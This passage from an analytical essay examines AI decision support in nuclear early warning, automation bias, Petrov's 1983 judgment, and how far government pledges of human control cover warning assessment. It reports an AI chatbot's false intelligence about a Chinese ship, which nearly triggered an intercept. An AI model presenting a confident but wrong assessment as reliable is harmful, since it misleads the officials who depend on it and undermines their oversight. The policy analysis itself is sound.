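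A descriptive system influences a leader's decision through what it displays and how it words it. A predictive system may present a guess about the enemy's intentions as confidently as it presents a missile's trajectory. When a system recommends an action and cannot explain why, the leader may not notice that it has left out an important part of the context. People also tend to overestimate a system that can talk to them fluently. And because the software works fast, everyone may feel obliged to respond sooner. Chernavskikh and Palayer think this time pressure is most dangerous where a country keeps missiles ready to launch within minutes, and less dangerous where it stores warheads separately from the launchers.

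Much of this reasoning is plausible but has little experimental evidence behind it. Automation bias does not by itself favour acting, since a crew that trusts its software too much will believe a false "all clear" as readily as a false attack warning, and would then miss a real attack. The push towards acting has to come from something else, such as the shortened time or a system tuned to avoid missing attacks. Chernavskikh and Palayer also write that AI lacks the ability to exercise doubt, which is too simple, since a program can report a probability of 0.2%. Their better point is that decision support can leave a person formally in charge while removing what that person needs to disagree.

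### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The error came from an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and Schuler (2026) summarised their story for the shipping news site gCaptain in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

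An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. The format apparently made it look like any other report, and the military began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, adds that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government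 one.

The account rests on four unnamed people, and only one of them claims that the episode "almost started a war". Boarding a ship is also very different from launching a nuclear weapon. Still, the episode is a more useful example of automation bias than the one Agahi gives, the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blame human error for the deaths at the school.

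People were in the loop throughout the ship case. The analyst read the chatbot's answer, others read the report, and officers planned the operation, but nobody caught the error until someone checked the original material. That check worked because the material still existed apart from the AI's summary and because a ship moves slowly. Petrov had only minutes to decide and much less material to check.

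### What would make doubt possible

An officer's doubts about a warning are useful only if there is something to check it against. The illustrative system gives a false alarm on 1 quiet night in 1,000. Suppose it has a second sensor that is equally good and fails for unrelated reasons. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, a first alarm means a 9% chance of attack, and a second raises that to about 99%. The gain disappears if the same cloud can set off both sensors, so the Soviet Union's decision to watch the missile fields from a second angle made sense. AI that combines the sensors into a single score could also lose this benefit by hiding their disagreement. The separate readings should stay on the screen so the officer can see when the satellite shows missiles and the radar does not.

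Operators need time to check a warning, because a second sensor may take several minutes to provide useful data, and a government that plans to launch on warning may not wait for it. A crew that rarely meets a false alarm also has to practise on simulated ones, including some that the software wrongly rates as real with high confidence. Chernavskikh and Palayer propose training standards for users of military AI, based on cross-checks between several sources, so that operators can challenge a recommendation and do not hand responsibility to the machine.

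Giving officers permission to disagree with an AI is harder. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him even though he was right. An officer who wrongly overrules a well-tested AI can expect much worse, whereas an officer who goes along with its mistake can blame the system.

In *Command and Control and AI, Oh My!*, a 2025 essay in Small Wars Journal, retired US Army lieutenant colonel Christopher Heatherly worries that people will end up rubber-stamping an AI's decisions if superiors will not back a commander who goes against its percentages. He proposes "Petrov's Law", which reserves the final decision to preserve or take life for the human ability to reason, empathise and understand consequences. He wants AI to inform commanders and thinks it could give them more time to consider their decisions.

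Petrov's Law is a sound rule about launch, but it would not prevent the disaster that Heatherly imagines. In his alternative 1983, an AI takes over Petrov's task, accepts the false report and passes it to the General Staff, who are too far from the sensors to spot the mistake and launch the whole Soviet arsenal in response. People still make the final decision, but they base it on a warning that nobody competent has questioned. The law does not cover sensors, time, training or the protection of officers who disagree. It would have to apply to the judgment that a warning is real, as well as to the order to fire, to protect the job that Petrov did.

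## What have governments promised about human control, and would the promises cover Petrov's job?

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Most of these promises preserve the role of the leader who decides whether to fire. A promise would preserve a job like Petrov's, which was to assess warnings, only if it also covered the information used to make that decision.

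| Commitment | What people must control | Does it protect the person who assesses warnings? |
|---|---|---|
| British, French and US working paper, July 2022 | Informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Probably |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions | Probably |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul summit on military AI, September 2024 | Same as the working paper | Probably |
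| US framework on AI in national security, October 2024 | Same as the Nuclear Posture Review | Probably, but only against replacement by AI |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Trump–Xi agreement, November 2026, as a US official described it | Military decisions and "major military actions" | Unclear |

### "Informing" and "executing"

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's public statement of nuclear policy, the United States promised that "in all cases" it would keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues quote this promise in their October 2025 report.

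Executing a decision means sending the order and firing the missiles, while informing it means supplying the information the president has when he decides. An officer's judgment about whether missiles are on the way informs that decision more directly than almost anything else, so on a natural reading an American Petrov would keep his job. The sentence is also not limited to AI, which matters because ordinary software can cause a false alarm too, as it did in 1983.

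The word "critical" weakens these promises because, as Su and colleagues note, no government has fully spelled out which actions it covers. The Pentagon could count a general's briefing to the president as the critical action and let software sort the satellite signals beforehand. The general would then be the human in the loop, but he would be passing on a machine's conclusion.

The wording resembles a working paper that Britain, France and the United States had submitted in July 2022 to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan quote its promise of "human control and involvement" in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a SIPRI paper published in March 2025. That promise is looser than one to keep a human in the loop. But the three governments also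 promised procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information" in a crisis. This helps a warning crew indirectly, because a leader who can wait gives the crew time to check a second sensor.

Britain and France have added little of their own about early warning. A French defence ethics committee wants clear chains of responsibility whatever functions AI performs, but an officer can be responsible for a warning he could not check. When a member of the House of Lords asked about AI in nuclear command in 2025, the British Ministry of Defence replied that research into the risks of AI "in sensitive applications" was under way.

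In October 2024 the Biden administration turned the American promise into a rule for government agencies. Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, reports that a framework published with a presidential memorandum banned agencies from using AI to remove the human from informing or executing the president's nuclear decisions. Agencies could seek waivers from some of the framework's other requirements, but not from this ban.

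The same framework allowed intelligence reports based solely on AI output, as long as the reader received sufficient warning. An assessment of a missile alarm should fall under the ban. A report that an enemy seems to be preparing for war might not, but it would affect how likely leaders thought an attack was before any alarm sounded. In the earlier calculation, that prior probability changed the answer roughly 80-fold. The warning may not offer much protection, since the AI-generated report about the Chinese ship apparently looked like any other report.

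### The Biden–Xi statement

On 16 November 2024 Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima. According to the White House, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese readout, as Su and colleagues quote it in their March paper, uses the same words about the decision.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters at a White House briefing that the two countries had never made this statement before. He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, but he worried that in the long term two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. "You need to start somewhere," he said, and build from basic principles. When asked whether the incoming Trump administration would carry out the agreement, he said he had no assurances.

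The statement does not define human control or provide a way to verify it. Verification would be hard in any case, because satellites can count missile silos, but nobody outside a command post can see whether an officer or a program classified a warning as real.

The promise also leaves out early warning. A government could let software assess the alarm, recommend a response and prepare the order, then give its leader two minutes to agree, without breaking the promise. Perimeter would comply, because an officer in a bunker made the final decision. The AI-run warning post in Heatherly's alternative 1983 would comply too.

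Messmer (2025) overstates the agreement in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* when she writes that the two presidents agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. A leader who controls the decision can still take an AI's advice on it.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

In September 2026 two Democratic members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, asked President Trump to get Xi to commit to keeping people in control of nuclear launches. The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026) quotes their letter: "AI should never launch a nuclear weapon by itself." They wrote that US policy already followed this principle and also barred AI from weakening nuclear safeguards. Similarly, a bill that members of Congress introduced in 2023 would have banned the use of government money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system, so it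 covered launch but not warning.

Trump and Xi met later that month and agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

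On the widest reading, Bessent's first phrase would protect Petrov's job, because deciding whether a warning is real is a military decision. But he also summarised the agreement as a rule that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, which would cover only the order to fire. The Chinese account is even vaguer, because in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to always remain under human control without mentioning military use. In 2024, by contrast, the two governments published the same wording. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new agreement will work.

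Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. According to EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026), the three produced general language on nuclear risks but no steps to implement it.

Russia had taken no clear official position on AI in nuclear forces when Su and colleagues reviewed the subject in October 2025. The commander of its missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, had said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the technology still needed more study. That judgment could change as AI improves. Putin's praise of Petrov in October 2026 came closer to defending the person who assesses warnings, but a remark at a forum does not bind his government.

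Treaty diplomacy has produced no firmer promises. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. In May the NPT review conference ended without an agreed document, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

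The UN General Assembly passed Resolution 79/239 in December 2024. It deals with military AI in general and calls for dialogue and compliance with international law.

### Why governments have resisted more precise texts

The United States tried to spread the wording of the 2022 working paper by putting it into a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, but removed it before opening the declaration to other countries that November. American officials explained that talks with allies had shown the subject needed "much more discussion". Su and colleagues, in their October report, add that officials from countries without nuclear weapons gave another reason in private, which was their fear that a promise of human control would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

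That objection is serious for a government that wants nobody to use nuclear weapons. But a rule can ban automated launches without making launches that people order acceptable, just as a ban on drunk driving does not make speeding acceptable. Governments could state this in one sentence of the text.

The Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action repeated the wording. More than 60 countries endorsed it, including four with nuclear weapons: Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States. China attended the summit but did not endorse the Blueprint. Two months later it accepted the Lima statement, and when a reporter asked Sullivan why, he declined to explain.

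Russia argues that it is too early to discuss rules for AI because countries have no common understanding of the subject. In UN discussions of autonomous weapons, it has also called debate over "forms and degrees of human involvement" inappropriate. Some analysts suspect that Russia wants to keep a possible military advantage. Russia's stated reason is also circular, since countries are unlikely to reach a common understanding without discussing the subject. Perry World House responds to a related argument, that AI changes too fast for any agreement to last. It argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so agreements would govern systems that develop over years rather than months.

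On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump had rejected global regulation of AI. A short political agreement with Xi is compatible with that position, but detailed international rules would be harder to reconcile with it.

### What "human control" can mean

Su and colleagues found broad agreement that people should control nuclear decisions, but little agreement about what control requires. If a warning post had a human in the loop, an alarm would go no further until an officer confirmed it. With a human "on the loop", the alarm would go up the chain of command unless the officer stopped it. In a still weaker arrangement, the alarm would go up automatically and the officer's opinion would follow. Podvig thinks the system worked this way in 1983. A government could describe any of these arrangements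 as human control over warning.

The first arrangement could delay news of a real attack, or lose it altogether if the officer were dead. A government might reasonably prefer to send the alarm and the officer's doubts together. Petrov's job depends on leaders receiving those doubts before they act, and knowing until then that the alarm is unconfirmed.

The United States and China also differ on what counts as nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). According to Su and colleagues, the American definition includes the equipment for knowing what is happening as well as for giving orders, while in China the term refers mainly to software for technical command systems. If both governments promised human control of NC3, the American promise would cover early warning, but the Chinese one might not.

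The phrase can also mean little when the human has almost no time to decide. In May 2025, India fired supersonic BrahMos missiles, with AI-based guidance, at a Pakistani air base near the country's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said his country had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. An officer with 30 seconds is in the loop, but he can do little more than accept what his screen shows. Pakistan has endorsed the Seoul wording, but it also has a strong incentive to use AI to speed up its assessments.

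### Why strategic stability makes warning matter more

Strategic stability is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up nuclear forces. AI could weaken it even without a role in launch decisions. A country that fears that AI will reveal the locations of its mobile missiles and submarines can respond by building more weapons or by planning to fire before the enemy's warheads land.

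Su and colleagues give examples of both. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argued for new missiles on mobile launchers because AI and better sensors might expose American submarines. The US government says China may be moving towards launch on warning, and a retired senior colonel of China's missile forces has written that China can retaliate before an enemy's weapons land. The United States keeps the same option, which it calls launch under attack, and relies on several independent sensors to establish that an attack has begun.

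The omission of early warning from the Biden–Xi statement matters because, for a government that launches on warning, the early-warning assessment may be the last check on whether an attack is real. The sensors it depends on are also at risk. AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radars and aircraft in 2024 and 2025, and every lost radar makes a false satellite alarm harder to disprove.

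SIPRI's researchers do not treat AI as the main cause of nuclear danger. The institute's 2020 study *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, by Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, examined how nuclear-armed states might adopt AI. In SIPRI's announcement of the study, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, Saalman says that AI is unlikely to be the trigger for nuclear use and that regional tensions and misread signals also affect how a crisis escalates. But she and her colleagues warned in the study that competition over military AI could damage relations before anyone put AI into a nuclear system.

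### From promises to checks

The 2020 study called for more openness about national AI programmes, joint work on AI safety and concrete limits on AI in nuclear forces. The March 2025 paper asked governments to go beyond the phrase "human in the loop" and say how much human control they require, and where. The October 2025 report has a longer list of recommendations, but only some of them would help a person in Petrov's position.

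Su and colleagues propose, as a near-term goal, an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, such as an unmanned submarine with a nuclear warhead. They think this is achievable because no country seems to operate one yet. The ban would not cover early-warning systems. They also suggest hotlines for incidents that involve AI. A call to the supposed attacker could help leaders judge an alarm, but Moscow and Washington already had a hotline in 1983, and a Soviet leader who feared a surprise attack would have had little reason to trust an American denial.

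Two other proposals relate more directly to Petrov's job. Governments could publish how they intend to use AI in their nuclear forces, and could include where a person must assess a warning. They could also set testing and safety standards for the software, with regular reviews. Su and colleagues warn that without definitions, accountability and technical benchmarks, a commitment to human control may not be a meaningful safeguard.

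A government can check its own systems without waiting for an agreement. One way to do so is a fail-safe review, an independent examination of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams argues that these reviews should cover AI. She argues that human control means little if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has shortened the time for a decision so much that people need AI to keep up. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately, but she doubts that either assumption still holds.

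Such a review could examine the parts of Petrov's job that a promise leaves out. Reviewers could measure how often a crew wrongly confirms simulated alarms, and check whether an officer's objection reaches the top of the chain of command in time. Rivals cannot see the results, which are secret, so a review may make a country's own weapons safer without reassuring anyone else. A review also depends on the government being willing to hear bad news about an expensive system.

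### The case for leaving the details open

One good argument for broad statements is that governments can agree on them. China declined to endorse the Seoul text, which covered "informing" decisions, but two months later accepted the Lima text, which did not. China may also have preferred a bilateral deal to a forum where Western countries had taken the lead, so the narrower wording may not have been the reason. Still, the sequence fits the idea that vagueness makes agreement easier. Messmer suggests extending the Lima promise to all nuclear-armed states or, if a joint text is too ambitious, having their leaders make separate statements.

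Precise wording could also forbid something useful. Messmer thinks AI in early warning might give leaders more time to decide, and a strict rule written today could prohibit a tool that would have caught the error of 1983. This is a good argument against banning AI from warning systems, but a weak one against promising that a person will also assess the warning, because governments could keep that promise and still give the person better software.

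Sullivan defended the Lima statement by arguing that a basic principle would be a foundation for more. Two years later, there is little sign of that. The Shenzhen agreement covers more kinds of military action than the Lima statement, but Bessent's account does not mention nuclear weapons and neither government has published a definition. A broad promise still has some value, because a leader who broke it openly would suffer politically. To cover Petrov's job, the promise would need to extend human control to "informing" the decision. Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States have already accepted that word, so the harder task is to persuade China, Russia, India, Israel and North Korea.
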